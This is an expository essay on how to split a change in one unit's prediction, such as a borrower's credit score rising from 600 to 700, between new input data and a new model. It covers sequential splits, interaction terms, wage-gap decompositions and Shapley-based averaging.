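# Attributing a Change in One Prediction to New Inputs or to a New Model

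## The problem and its four predictions

A predictive model often scores the same case more than once. Banks rescore borrowers, hospitals recompute a patient's risk, and software teams send a stored prompt to each new version of a language model. When two scores for one case differ, the reason can be new information about the case, a new model, or both. Attributing the change means deciding how much of the difference is due to each.

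Suppose a borrower's credit score rose from 600 to 700 over the past year. During that time, the borrower paid off some debts, which changed the credit file, and the scoring company replaced its model. How many of the 100 points come from the file, and how many from the model? *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) starts from nearly the same case, in which a person who had a very low score a year ago now has a high one, either because the system got a new model or because the person grew richer.

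The models used to score borrowers do change. For decades, American lenders who sold mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy them, had to supply a score from one model, Classic FICO. Since 9 September 2026, every approved lender may instead use a newer model, VantageScore 4.0, according to the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) in *Credit Scores* (2026). The choice matters for individual borrowers. In *Cracking the tape* (2024), the consulting firm Milliman compared the two scores on 4.07 million loans and found a correlation of only 0.73, with either score sometimes far above the other.

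The rest needs a little notation. The single case under study, here the borrower, is the *unit*. The *input* is everything the model receives about the unit, here the credit file. The *model* is the function that turns an input into an output. "Old" refers to the first scoring and "new" to the second. Y(model, input) is the output of the named model on the named input, with the model always first, so Y(new, old) is the new model run on the old file. Two models and two files make four predictions:

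| | Old file | New file |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | Y(old, old) = 600 | Y(old, new) = 630 |
| **New model** | Y(new, old) = 640 | Y(new, new) = 700 |

The borrower saw only two of these numbers, 600 last year and 700 this year. The other two are the *swap predictions*, which nobody ran at the time and which must be computed separately. This year's model gives 640 on last year's file, and last year's model gives 630 on this year's file.

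The two missing predictions are unusually easy to obtain, because we can run the old model on the new inputs and the new model on the old inputs. With most questions about what would have happened, the missing outcome can never be observed, since a doctor, for example, cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Budhathoki and colleagues call the missing predictions counterfactual terms, and their basic method needs only four model evaluations, two of which have already happened.

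To compute all four predictions, the company must keep the retired model in working order, the code that prepared its inputs, and an unaltered copy of the old file. The old file must also contain every field that the new model reads, and it may not. Newer credit models use extra data such as rent payments, as well as "trended" data (a record of how a person's credit use developed over time). When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of past loans, they began with loans acquired in April 2013 because, according to FHFA, that is when reliable trended data from all three national credit bureaus starts. Together with Classic FICO scores for the same loans, that release supplies one column of the table (two models on one file) for millions of people.

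### What each party would do with the answer

The borrower wants to know whether the year's effort raised the score, and whether the gain will last. A lender that still used the old model would see 630. This matters in practice because current mortgage rules let lenders choose the model for each loan. Neither change alone would have got this borrower a loan from a lender that requires 650, but either would have been enough at a lender that requires 620.

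The lender wants to know whether the borrower has become a safer customer. A 40-point rise on an unchanged file is no evidence that the borrower's finances improved, although the new model may assess them more accurately. The same score can also correspond to different levels of risk under the two models. Milliman found that loans scoring above 740 on VantageScore 4.0 had default rates about 41% higher than loans in the same range on Classic FICO. The gap was about 17% in a sample that excluded the pandemic. If a lender learns that a rise came mostly from the model, it should therefore review its cutoffs and prices before offering the borrower better terms. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did something similar in September 2026, when they adjusted their upfront fees to align the two models.

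An auditor cares less about the loan than about how the bank manages its models. American bank regulators describe the division of labour in the Federal Reserve's non-binding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validation staff check whether a model performs as expected, and the bank considers recalibrating or rebuilding it when performance drifts. Internal auditors generally evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, rather than checking the models themselves. An auditor who found that many scores had moved on unchanged files would ask who validated the update and want to see the documentation. If many scores had moved because the files changed, the auditor would look at the data instead.

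Medicine has a version of the problem in which the person's own input does not change at all. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated updates that added laboratory results to emergency department risk models. Some patients had no laboratory results yet, so the update brought no new measurements for them. They moved anyway. On a list of the 20% of visits with the highest predicted chance of admission, the updated model caught 4.2% of the admitted patients without laboratory results. A model retrained on the old inputs caught 18.8%. The updated model caught more patients overall, so a check on total performance would have missed the problem. (A place on a list also depends on everyone else's scores, and other patients did have new data. The two-by-two table applies to a patient's own score.)

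The philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for when even experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. In his example, a doctor enters identical details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor may favor the later diagnosis merely because it comes from the latest version, but he points out that an update does not guarantee a better answer in every case.

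### Why SHAP and similar methods do not help

Many tools already explain single predictions. Most do *feature attribution*, which Sundararajan and Najmi define in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) as distributing a model's score for a specific input among that input's features. For a loan applicant, it would show how much income and existing debt each contributed to the score.

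Many of these methods are based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the causes that jointly produced it. Each cause's share is the average change in the total when that cause is added, taken over every possible order of adding the causes one at a time.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies this rule to the features of one input. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average prediction before any of the person's features are known. It then reveals the features one by one, records how the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. These averages are the features' contributions, and they add up to the difference between the base value and the actual prediction. If the old model's average score were 680, SHAP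 would divide the borrower's 80-point shortfall from that average among features such as debts and payment history.

That calculation uses the same model for both predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the quantity that most such methods divide as f(x) − f(x′), where the same function f is evaluated at the input x and at a reference point x′. The borrower's 100 points are the difference between predictions from two different models, and a formula with only one f has no term for the effect of replacing the model.

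Running SHAP on each score separately and subtracting the results can credit an input with a change that came from the model, even in a very simple case. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. Suppose the borrower has five credit cards in both years and the average applicant has three. If the old model takes off 5 points per card and the new model takes off 2, the cards' contribution goes from −10 to −4. Subtraction then credits the cards with a gain of 6 points, all of which came from the change of model.

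Another workaround is to use last year's file as the reference point. This explains a change over time, but only under one model. It accounts for only 30 of the 100 points with the old model (from 600 to 630), or 60 with the new one (from 640 to 700).

Budhathoki and colleagues consider a cleverer repair, which combines the two models into one and treats the choice between them as an extra feature with the values "old" and "new". SHAP could then give that feature a contribution. But SHAP's base value is an average over a population, so somebody has to decide how often the feature is "new" in that population, and nothing about the borrower determines that frequency.

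Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, compare models directly by subtracting one version's feature attributions from another's to find out which features the new version relies on more. They run both versions on the same input, so they cover only a change of model, within one column of the table. Even there, the feature scores they use need not add up to the change in output, and they report the size of the mismatch as a warning sign. Their method is useful for auditing an update, but it doesn't cover our borrower's case, where the file changed as well.

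### One borrower or all of them

A lender could instead ask why the *average* score of its customers rose, which is a much older question. The Kitagawa-Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, which goes back to a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa, compares linear regressions for two groups or two periods and splits the difference in means into a part due to different inputs and a part due to different coefficients. More recent methods handle whole distributions. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, breaks a joint distribution into the causal relationships that generate each variable and attributes the overall shift to the ones that changed. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) applies such a method to machine-learning systems. The method replaces the relationships for some variables in last period's data-generating process with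 the current ones and measures the effect.

At the population level, "the inputs changed" can mean that different people applied. A single borrower has just an earlier file and a later one, which do not form a distribution.

Averages can also hide most of what happens to individuals. Across Milliman's loans, VantageScore 4.0 was on average just 1.44% higher than Classic FICO, despite large individual gaps in both directions. Budhathoki and colleagues found the same contrast in survey data on the earnings of 595 American heads of household in 1976 and 1982. They fitted a linear model of earnings for each year and divided each person's change between the model and the inputs. Summed over everyone, about 76% of the growth came from the change in the model and 24% from changed inputs. Yet for the person whose earnings had risen most, the inputs mattered more. That person had six more years of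 work experience and had worked 50 weeks in the year instead of 40. One can add up individual results to get the population figure, as they did, but cannot recover individual results from the population figure.

### The formal problem

Budhathoki and colleagues call the first situation the background and the second the foreground. Write f₁ and x₁ for the old model and input, and f₂ and x₂ for the new ones. The change to explain is

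Δy = f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₁),

which for the borrower is Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = 700 − 600 = 100. The task is to say how much of Δy the change from f₁ to f₂ accounts for, and how much the change from x₁ to x₂ does. One may then want to divide the input's part further, among the individual variables. The paper's word for f is "mechanism", because the function need not be a piece of software. The process that sets people's wages is a mechanism too.

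Their main assumption is that f is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so each cell of the table holds exactly one number. Credit models are normally deterministic. A language model that samples its words at random is not, although developers can often make it nearly so. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies questions that an old version answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. It uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment. This makes the answers reproducible, so a changed answer to an unchanged prompt is due to the new version.

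Treating f as an algorithm also removes a difficulty found in most causal questions. The inputs cause the output because the algorithm computes the output from them. The program returns the same result whether income affects marital status in the real world or the reverse. The arithmetic also stays the same even if the score poorly predicts whether the borrower will repay. However, treating f this way narrows what the swap predictions mean. The 630 is what the old model returns for this year's file, not a forecast of how the borrower would have fared if the company had kept that model. The borrower might then have behaved differently and ended the year with a different file.

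Even all four predictions don't determine how to divide the change between the inputs and the model. The new model raises the old file's prediction by 40 points but the new file's by 70, so the model's share depends on which file we use to measure it.

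## Changing the model first or the input first

The simplest way to divide the borrower's 100 points is to go from last year's score to this year's in two steps, changing one cause at each step and attributing the resulting change in score to that cause. This division is called a *sequential split*, and there are two of them because either the model or the input can change first.

If we change the model first, the score on the old file rises from 600 to 640, so we attribute 40 points to the model. Switching to the new file then raises the score to 700, so we attribute the other 60 points to the input. If we change the file first instead, the old model returns 630, so we attribute 30 points to the input and the remaining 70 to the model.

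| | Model share | Input share |
|---|---|---|
| **Model first** | 40 | 60 |
| **Input first** | 70 | 30 |

Both rows add up to 100, as *completeness* requires. Both also have the *dummy property*: a cause that did not change would get zero. Budhathoki and colleagues treat these requirements as axioms for any method of this kind, but they don't help us choose between the rows, because both rows meet them. The main reason for the rise is the borrower's finances in one row and the new model in the other.

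### Where the disagreement comes from

Reversing the order moves 30 points from one cause to the other. To see why, subtract the model's share when it goes first from its share when it goes second:

[Y(new, new) − Y(old, new)] − [Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)] = 70 − 40 = 30.

Removing the brackets gives Y(new, new) − Y(new, old) − Y(old, new) + Y(old, old). This is the *interaction*, the part of the change that appears only when both the model and the input change. The same subtraction for the input also gives 30 (60 − 30), as it must if each row adds up to 100.

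The 30 points could arise if the borrower paid off three debts and the old model subtracts 10 points per debt while the new one subtracts 20. Clearing the debts then adds 30 points under the old model and 60 under the new. The extra 30 points depend on both the repayment and the new model, and are attributed to whichever change is made second.

The interaction is zero exactly when the new model changes both files' scores by the same amount. If the scoring company had added 40 points to everyone's score, the order would not matter. With linear models, the interaction is the sum, over all features, of the change in the feature's weight times the change in its value. It is therefore zero if the borrower's file changed only in entries whose weights stayed the same, or if positive and negative products happen to cancel. Biewen (2013) proves in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*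 that, with any number of causes, all orders agree if and only if every interaction is zero.

Order effects can be very large in real data. Biewen describes an extreme case from East Germany after reunification in 1990, when unemployment and the income gap between people with and without jobs both rose steeply. Adding the later unemployment to the income structure of 1990 has almost no effect on the income distribution, because under near-socialism the unemployed were not much poorer than anyone else. Adding it to the income structure of a few years later has a very large effect. The effect attributed to unemployment therefore depends on whether the analyst changes unemployment or the income structure first.

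### Leaving the interaction unassigned

Biewen's answer is to stop forcing the interaction into either share and to report three parts:

- new model alone: Y(new, old) − Y(old, old) = 40
- new input alone: Y(old, new) − Y(old, old) = 30
- interaction: 30

This contains more information than either sequential split. Adding the interaction to the input's 30 gives the model-first split, and adding it to the model's 40 gives the input-first split. The reverse is impossible because the shares of 40 and 60 alone don't determine the 630.

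The interaction can also be informative in itself. Biewen studied the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. On its own, the change in what the labor market paid accounted for about 35% of the rise, and the change in the tax system for about 25%. Together they accounted for only 48%. The tax cuts widened the gap between taxpayers and people who earned too little to pay tax, but changes in the labor market had meanwhile left more people with low incomes, which the cuts did not affect. In the sequential splits, the tax system's share ranges from 13% to 28%, depending on the order. One of those figures alone would not show that the effect of the reform depended on wages.

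The three-part split does not fully answer the borrower's question, because it assigns 70 of the 100 points to one cause or the other and leaves 30 attributed to both together. Someone dividing a bonus between the team that built the model and the team that improved the data would still have to decide what to do with those 30.

The result also depends on the starting point. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) gives the reverse calculation for comparisons between groups, and it works for the borrower too. From this year's 700, going back to the old model alone lowers the score by 70 points, and going back to the old file alone lowers it by 60. Undoing both lowers it by only 100, so the interaction is now −30. The model alone accounts for 40 points measured from last year and 70 measured from this year. Biewen's version doesn't depend on order, but it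 still requires a choice of base. The old state is a sensible base for a change over time.

### The interaction depends on the scale

Whether there is an interaction can depend on how we measure the output. In y = b·x, for example, b could be the price of a product, x the quantity sold and y the revenue. If b rises from 1 to 2 and x from 1 to 3, revenue rises from 1 to 6. The new price alone would bring revenue to 2 and the new quantity alone would bring it to 3, so the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. The price accounts for 1 of the 5 extra units of revenue (20%) if we change it first and 3 (60%) if we change it second.

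On a logarithmic scale, ln y = ln b + ln x, so the price adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the quantity adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10, in either order. The interaction is zero, and the price's share of the rise is 39%. The price and quantity are the same as before, but the logarithmic scale measures the factor by which each cause multiplied revenue rather than the amount it added, and that factor doesn't depend on which cause changed first.

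The order can also matter in medical risk models. Many of them add up the evidence on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of the event) and then convert the sum to a probability. Suppose a patient starts at log-odds of −2, and a new model and a new laboratory result each add 1 regardless of the other, so the two changes don't interact on that scale. The probability rises from 12% to 27% with either change alone and to 50% with both. Whichever change comes first is credited with 15 percentage points, and the other with 23.

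The scale should be the one on which somebody cares about the output, even if an interaction remains. Choosing a scale because it removes the interaction is unconvincing, since such a scale is too easy to find. For example, counting every point above 640 as half a point, which no lender does, would remove the borrower's interaction and attribute 40 points to the model and 30 to the file in either order.

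Some interactions remain under every rescaling that keeps outputs in the same rank order. Budhathoki and colleagues give an example in which the old model returns x, the new model returns −x, and the input goes from 1 to −1. The output is 1 before and after, but either change alone would have produced −1. In the model-first split, the model gets −2 and the input +2. In the input-first split, the signs are reversed. Under any such rescaling, each change still lowers the output if made first and raises it if made second.

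### From a score to a decision

A lender's cut-off is also a change of scale, and a drastic one, since it turns every score into a yes or a no. Count a refusal as 0 and an approval as 1, and the borrower's four predictions look like this at three lenders:

| Cut-off | Neither change (600) | New file only (630) | New model only (640) | Both (700) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **650** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
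| **635** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **620** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

At 650, neither change alone leads to approval, so the interaction accounts for the entire change in outcome. A sequential split attributes all of it to whichever change comes second. The lender could write "we approved you because you paid off your debts" in one letter and "we approved you because we changed our model" in another, and a valid sequential split would support each explanation. The three-part split is better here because it shows that both changes were necessary.

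With a cutoff of 635, the new model alone is enough for approval and the new file alone is not, so both orders attribute the approval entirely to the model. The repayment raised the score by between 30 and 60 points but made no difference to the decision. With a cutoff of 620, either change alone would be enough, so the approval is attributed entirely to whichever comes first.

The interaction in the *score* is 30 in all three cases. An explanation of the score therefore cannot replace an explanation of the decision, which can be more or less ambiguous. For this borrower, the two orders give the same explanation of the approval only at cut-offs from 631 to 640.

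### The same problem in wage gaps and death rates

Social scientists have dealt with this problem since the 1950s, using methods that many recent papers call the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their different age structures. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) describes two versions of the method in her 1955 paper. The first splits the difference into a part due to the groups' composition and a part due to the rates within each category, and the second adds a part for the interaction between the two.

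In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version for wages, based on regression. The researcher fits one linear model for each group. Write X̄ for a group's average characteristics, such as education and experience, and β for what the labor market pays for them. The gap in average wages between groups A and B is then

X̄_A·β_A − X̄_B·β_B = (X̄_A − X̄_B)·β_B + X̄_A·(β_A − β_B).

Economists call the part that comes from characteristics "explained" and the rest "unexplained", and they often read the unexplained part as discrimination. But one can equally well write

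X̄_A·β_A − X̄_B·β_B = (X̄_A − X̄_B)·β_A + X̄_B·(β_A − β_B),

which gives different numbers. Suppose men average 12 years of experience and earn $2 an hour for each year, while women average 10 years and earn $1.50. The gap is $24 − $15 = $9. At women's rates of pay, the two extra years explain $3 of it. At men's rates they explain $4. The difference is the interaction, (12 − 10) × ($2 − $1.50) = $1, which the three-part version reports separately.

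Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the later Oaxaca-Blinder method. The two are equivalent when the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is categorical, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Oaxaca and Sierminska object to the now common practice of putting all three names on any wage regression, because Kitagawa did not use regressions.

An interaction in such data is often easy to interpret. Biewen compared German wages in services with wages in the rest of the economy and found a gap of 0.145 in average log wages. Differences in characteristics alone accounted for 0.083, and differences in rates of pay alone for another 0.083. Together these exceed the gap by about 0.021, so the interaction was about −0.021. It was negative partly because women earned less in services and made up a larger share of the workers there.

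Researchers have long disputed which group's rates of pay to use as the reference. Oaxaca called this an index number problem, since anyone who builds a price index must similarly choose between the old basket of goods and the new one. Jann sets out the main answers. The analyst should use men's coefficients as the fair market rates if employers underpay women and pay men correctly, and women's coefficients if employers overpay men and pay women correctly.

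Other economists thought that both happen at once and proposed compromises. Reimers averaged the two sets of coefficients, which amounts to averaging the two orders. Cotton weighted each set by the size of its group. Neumark took the coefficients from a single regression on everyone. Jann points out that Neumark's method can count part of the unexplained gap as explained. If men have more education and employers also pay a premium for being male, a regression that ignores sex will credit some of that premium to education. Jann therefore proposes including sex in the pooled regression.

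None of these proposals has settled the disagreement. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* still lists sensitivity to the reference group as one of the method's drawbacks.

### What carries over to one borrower

The same arithmetic applies, with this year's scoring as group A and last year's as group B. Choosing a reference group is the same as choosing which change to make first, because using the old model to measure the effect of the change in the file means changing the input first, and using the new model means changing the model first.

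Most of the arguments about discrimination do not apply to the borrower's case. Labor economists are looking for the rates that a fair market would pay, which may be neither group's. The borrower's two models are both real programs, and explaining what changed does not require an ideal third one. Jann also warns that the unexplained part of a wage gap includes the effect of anything the researcher failed to measure, but a scoring model has no unmeasured inputs.

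We don't need the linear formula either, because we can separate the overall effects of the model and the input by running each model on each file. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) tried to extend the wage-gap method to curved relationships using two popular machine learning techniques. Both could report a difference in how a feature affects the outcome even when that relationship was identical in the two populations. The errors arise when the method splits the relationship into separate terms for individual features, which running each model on each file doesn't require.

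A group average can also hide interactions that matter to individuals. Suppose the interaction is +30 points for half of a lender's customers and −30 for the other half. Both orders then give the same attribution for the change in the average score, even though their attributions differ by 30 points for every customer. A lender that checks only the portfolio average would conclude that the order doesn't matter.

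### Is there a right order?

Quintero and colleagues write that in general there is no reason to prefer one order over the other. A particular case might still provide one, most obviously when the comparison is over time, since last year comes before this year, while a comparison of men and women has no such order. Budhathoki and colleagues average the two orders by default but accept that an analyst may follow a natural order where there is one.

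Suppose the borrower cleared the debts in March and the company changed its model in September. The score was then 630 over the summer, even if nobody looked it up. The input-first split is therefore an accurate record of events, because the score rose by 30 in March and by 70 in September.

Time order is much weaker as a way of giving credit. If the company had launched the new model in February, the same repayment would have earned 60 points instead of 30, and the borrower would still have ended the year on 700. Anyone who says that the repayment "really" contributed 30 points has to explain why its share should depend on the company's release schedule. Often the changes have no clear order anyway, since people tend to pay off debts month by month, and in East Germany unemployment and the income gap grew over the same years. Time order means more when the first change causes the second,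 as when users rewrite their prompts to suit a new image model.

A more mundane reason is that one of the swap predictions may be unavailable. Each sequential split uses only three of the four predictions. A company that has deleted its old model but kept last year's score and file can still run the new model on the old file and compute the model-first split. If the old file lacks fields that the new model uses, only the input-first split is possible. It is reasonable to report the one available split rather than none, but its availability doesn't show that it is the right one, and the company cannot tell how much the order matters without the missing prediction.

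The best argument for choosing one order applies when someone has a decision to make and controls only one of the causes. A lender deciding whether to keep the new model cannot change the borrower's file, so it should hold the file at its present state and compare 630 with 700. For the lender, the new model adds 70 points. A borrower deciding whether to pay off debts cannot choose the scoring model. If the new model is already in use, the borrower should compare 640 with 700, so repayment adds 60 points. In general, a decision-maker should vary what they control and hold everything else at the value it will have when the decision takes effect. Aleksei Opacic's abstract for Harvard's Applied Statistics Workshop, *Aleksei Opacic presents Disparity Analysis*, makes a related distinction for gaps between groups. A descriptive approach, such as the wage-gap method, divides up the existing gap,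 while a prescriptive one works out how the gap would change if somebody intervened on a cause that people can manipulate.

I think the argument succeeds for each decision, but what it supports is an effect and not a division.

The lender's 70 and the borrower's 60 add up to 130 instead of 100 because both include the 30-point interaction. If the lender's figure stays at 70, the borrower's has to drop to 30, which is what the repayment would have been worth under a model the company has retired.

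## Averaging the two orders

The lender's 70 points and the borrower's 60 are both useful for decisions, but they don't help someone who has to divide the 100 points, such as a manager splitting a bonus between two teams. If nothing favors one order over the other, the obvious compromise is the *symmetric split*, which is the average of the two sequential splits. The new model gets 40 points in one order and 70 in the other, so its share is 55. The new file gets 60 and 30, so its share is 45.

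Budhathoki and colleagues derive it from the Shapley value because they consider any single order arbitrary. Suppose there are n causes, and the analyst switches them from old to new one at a time. Let C(w | A) be the change in the output when cause w switches after the causes in the set A have already switched. The Shapley share of w is then

π(w) = Σ C(w | A) / (n × K),

where the sum runs over every possible set A of the other causes, and K is the number of sets of the same size as A. With only a model and an input, n is 2. Either the other cause has not switched yet or it has, and K is 1 both times, so each case gets a weight of one half:

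- model share = ½[Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)] + ½[Y(new, new) − Y(old, new)] = ½(40) + ½(70) = 55
- input share = ½[Y(old, new) − Y(old, old)] + ½[Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)] = ½(30) + ½(60) = 45

The paper calls this method COARSE-ATTRIB. It is coarse because it treats the whole file as one cause. A finer version also gives each feature its own share.

Adding half of the interaction to what each cause does alone gives the same numbers, 40 + 15 = 55 for the model and 30 + 15 = 45 for the inputs. Unlike the three-part split, this result doesn't depend on the starting point. Starting from this year's score gives the model 70 − 15, which is also 55.

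The interaction can also reduce both shares. In Biewen's German data, the labor market and the tax system together explained 12 percentage points less of the rise in inequality than the sum of their separate effects. Averaging the two orders subtracts 6 points from each effect, leaving 29% and 19%.

### Linear models, prices and quantities

For linear models the symmetric split has a short formula. Write β for a feature's weight and x for its value, and add up over all the features:

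- input share = Σ ½(β_old + β_new) × (x_new − x_old)
- model share = Σ ½(x_old + x_new) × (β_new − β_old)

So each change counts at the average of the other cause's old and new values.

The borrower's four predictions fit two linear models. The old one starts at 630 points and subtracts 10 per debt, and the new one starts at 700 and subtracts 20. The borrower went from three debts to none. The average penalty is 15 points per debt, so paying off three debts accounts for 45 points. The new model's starting score is 70 points higher, but its penalty is 10 points higher per debt. At the borrower's average of 1.5 debts, the higher penalty takes off 15 points, so the model change accounts for 55.

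In the regressions that Budhathoki and colleagues fitted to the earnings data from the first section, a white-collar job added 0.43 to log earnings in 1976 but only 0.26 in 1982. For somebody who moved from a blue-collar to a white-collar job between those years, the formula gives the move a contribution of 0.345, the average of the two coefficients. The fall in the premium contributes −0.085, half of the drop, because this person had a white-collar job in only one of the two years. For somebody with a white-collar job in both years, it would contribute the full −0.17.

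Reimers's compromise for the wage gap is the same calculation. In the earlier example, men's two extra years of experience explain $3.50 of the $9 gap, the average of $3 and $4.

Bennet used the same formula in 1920 to divide a change in spending into a part due to prices and a part due to quantities. Most index number theory uses ratios instead, so a doubling of spending might be split into a price index of 1.6 and a quantity index of 1.25, which multiply to 2. With differences, the price and quantity parts add up to the change in value. *Index Number Theory Using Differences Rather Than Ratios* (Diewert, 2005) traces this approach to Bennet and Montgomery in the 1920s. Diewert and Fox (2017) report that business and accounting writers tend to favor differences. This makes sense, since a company whose revenue rose by $5 million usually wants the explanation in dollars.

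When the product's price rose from 1 to 2 and its sales rose from 1 to 3, its revenue rose from 1 to 6. Revenue is the area of a rectangle whose sides are price and quantity. The added area consists of a strip of 1 for the higher price on the old quantity, a strip of 2 for the extra quantity at the old price, and a corner of 2 that exists only because both sides grew. Bennet's rule splits the corner equally between price and quantity, so it attributes 2 of the increase to price and 3 to quantity.

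Economists later found a deeper reason to use this rule for consumer spending. Diewert calls an index *superlative* if it uses only observed prices and quantities but exactly matches a measure based on consumers' preferences whenever those preferences belong to some flexible family. *Exact and Superlative Price and Quantity Indicators* (2009) extends the idea to differences and shows that Bennet's formula qualifies for one such family. This justification doesn't transfer to credit scores because it relies on consumers choosing what to buy in light of prices, and the entries in a credit file aren't chosen to suit the scoring model's weights.

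Bennet's rule needs a product of prices and quantities. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) gives a framework based on the Shapley value that works for any function of any number of factors. Shorrocks developed it to study inequality, and economists have since applied it to questions such as why more people claim disability insurance. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) works through an outcome that contains the product of two variables, X₂ and X₃. X₃ appears nowhere else in the formula, so adding it has no effect unless X₂ is already there, but the decomposition still assigns X₃ half of the product term. The new model would likewise get half of the interaction even if it had left the old file's score at 600.

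The borrower's problem is easier than many of the economists' problems. These economists often explain a level rather than a change, so they need a "null" value for each factor they remove, and it isn't always clear what, for example, an economy with no price adjustment would look like. For the borrower, the null values are last year's model and last year's file.

### What the rule assumes

Both sequential splits satisfy completeness and the dummy property, and so does any fixed mixture of them, such as 90% of one and 10% of the other. These two properties alone therefore do not determine the split of 55 and 45. Audoly and colleagues state that the Shapley-based rule is the only one that satisfies both of them along with symmetry and additivity.

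Symmetry means that causes with identical effects get identical shares. The sequential splits violate it. At the 650 cutoff, approval requires both the new model and the new file, yet the model-first split attributes the whole approval to the file.

Symmetry alone does not single out averaging, because a *proportional rule* also treats identical causes identically. The model alone adds 40 points and the file alone adds 30, so this rule divides the 100 points in the ratio 40:30, or about 57 and 43. The shares add up to 100, and a model that never changes the output gets zero. Many people would find this at least as natural as splitting the interaction equally, since the cause that did more alone also gets more of the joint effect.

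What the proportional rule lacks is additivity: if an output is the sum of two parts, a cause's share of the whole should be the sum of its shares of the parts. Suppose the borrower's score is the sum of a payment history part and a debt part:

| | Payment history | Debt | Whole score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old file | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| New model, old file | 340 | 300 | 640 |
| Old model, new file | 300 | 330 | 630 |
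| New model, new file | 340 | 360 | 700 |
| **Model share, proportional rule** | 40 | 0 | 57 |
| **Model share, symmetric split** | 40 | 15 | 55 |

The proportional rule attributes 40 points to the model when applied to each of the two parts, but 57 when applied to their sum, the whole score. The symmetric split attributes 55 points to the model in both cases.

Any table of four predictions is the sum of a starting value and three simpler tables. In the borrower's case, the first contains a 40-point effect of the model alone, the second a 30-point effect of the file alone, and the third a 30-point effect that appears only when both change. By completeness and the dummy property, the model gets the 40 points in the first table and the file gets the 30 in the second. The two causes are interchangeable in the third table, so symmetry gives each of them 15. By additivity, any rule with these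 properties must attribute 55 points to the model and 45 to the file.

Philosophers would question completeness, although it looks as harmless as the dummy property. Additivity is harder to defend as a truth about causes. Audoly and colleagues defend it as convenient, calling it a "useful closure requirement", and it is convenient when results are added up across customers. If the two parts of the score are treated as two customers, the same table shows that a lender using the proportional rule would get one figure by adding up its customers' shares and another by dividing the total change. Budhathoki and colleagues could add up 595 individual results into one figure for the whole sample without this problem.

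The same result can be derived from a different assumption, without additivity. Young did this for the Shapley value in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), which Shorrocks cites. Suppose that a cause's share may depend only on its own effects, which for the new model are 40 points on the old file and 70 on the new one. Consider another borrower for whom the new model has the same effects, and whose new file also adds 40 points under the old model and 70 under the new one. That borrower's score rises by 110 points and the two causes are interchangeable, so each must get 55. The new model has the same effects in the original case, so it must get 55 there too. The proportional rule violates this assumption because it gives the model 57 points in the original case and 55 in the other.

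The proportional rule's result also depends on which year's score is the starting point. If we measure back from this year's score, the model alone accounts for 70 points and the file alone for 60, and the model's share falls from 57 to 54. At the 650 cutoff, neither change has any effect alone, so the rule divides by zero. If the effects have opposite signs, the rule can assign shares much larger than the total change. Suppose the model alone adds 10 points, the file alone subtracts 9, and together they add 10. The proportional rule then gives the model 100 points and the file −90, whereas the symmetric split gives 14.5 and −4.5.

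Symmetry is the most debatable of the four assumptions because it requires the analyst to ignore everything outside the table, including which change came first, who made it and who could have prevented it. That is reasonable if the analyst knows nothing relevant beyond the four predictions, but less so otherwise, which is why Budhathoki and colleagues let a natural order override the average. An analyst who drops symmetry but keeps the other three assumptions must still choose what fraction of the interaction goes to the model. Zero gives the model-first split and one gives the input-first split, but nothing in the table determines which fraction is right.

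### Two changes with shares of zero

Budhathoki and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of averaging. It arises in their example from the last section, where the model and the input both flip sign and the output stays at 1, although either change alone would have moved it by −2. The interaction is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +4, and the shares are

- model: ½(−2) + ½(+2) = 0
- input: ½(−2) + ½(+2) = 0

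One would expect two changes that each have a large effect to each get a nonzero attribution. The paper calls the example contrived but says such cases seem almost unavoidable when the method averages contributions that can be negative.

Any rule that satisfies completeness and symmetry, not just averaging, would give zero to each cause in this example. The output didn't change, so completeness requires the shares to add up to zero. The two causes have identical effects, so symmetry requires the shares to be equal, which makes both zero. The dummy property gives zero to any cause that did not change, but the example shows that a cause with a share of zero may still have changed and mattered a lot.

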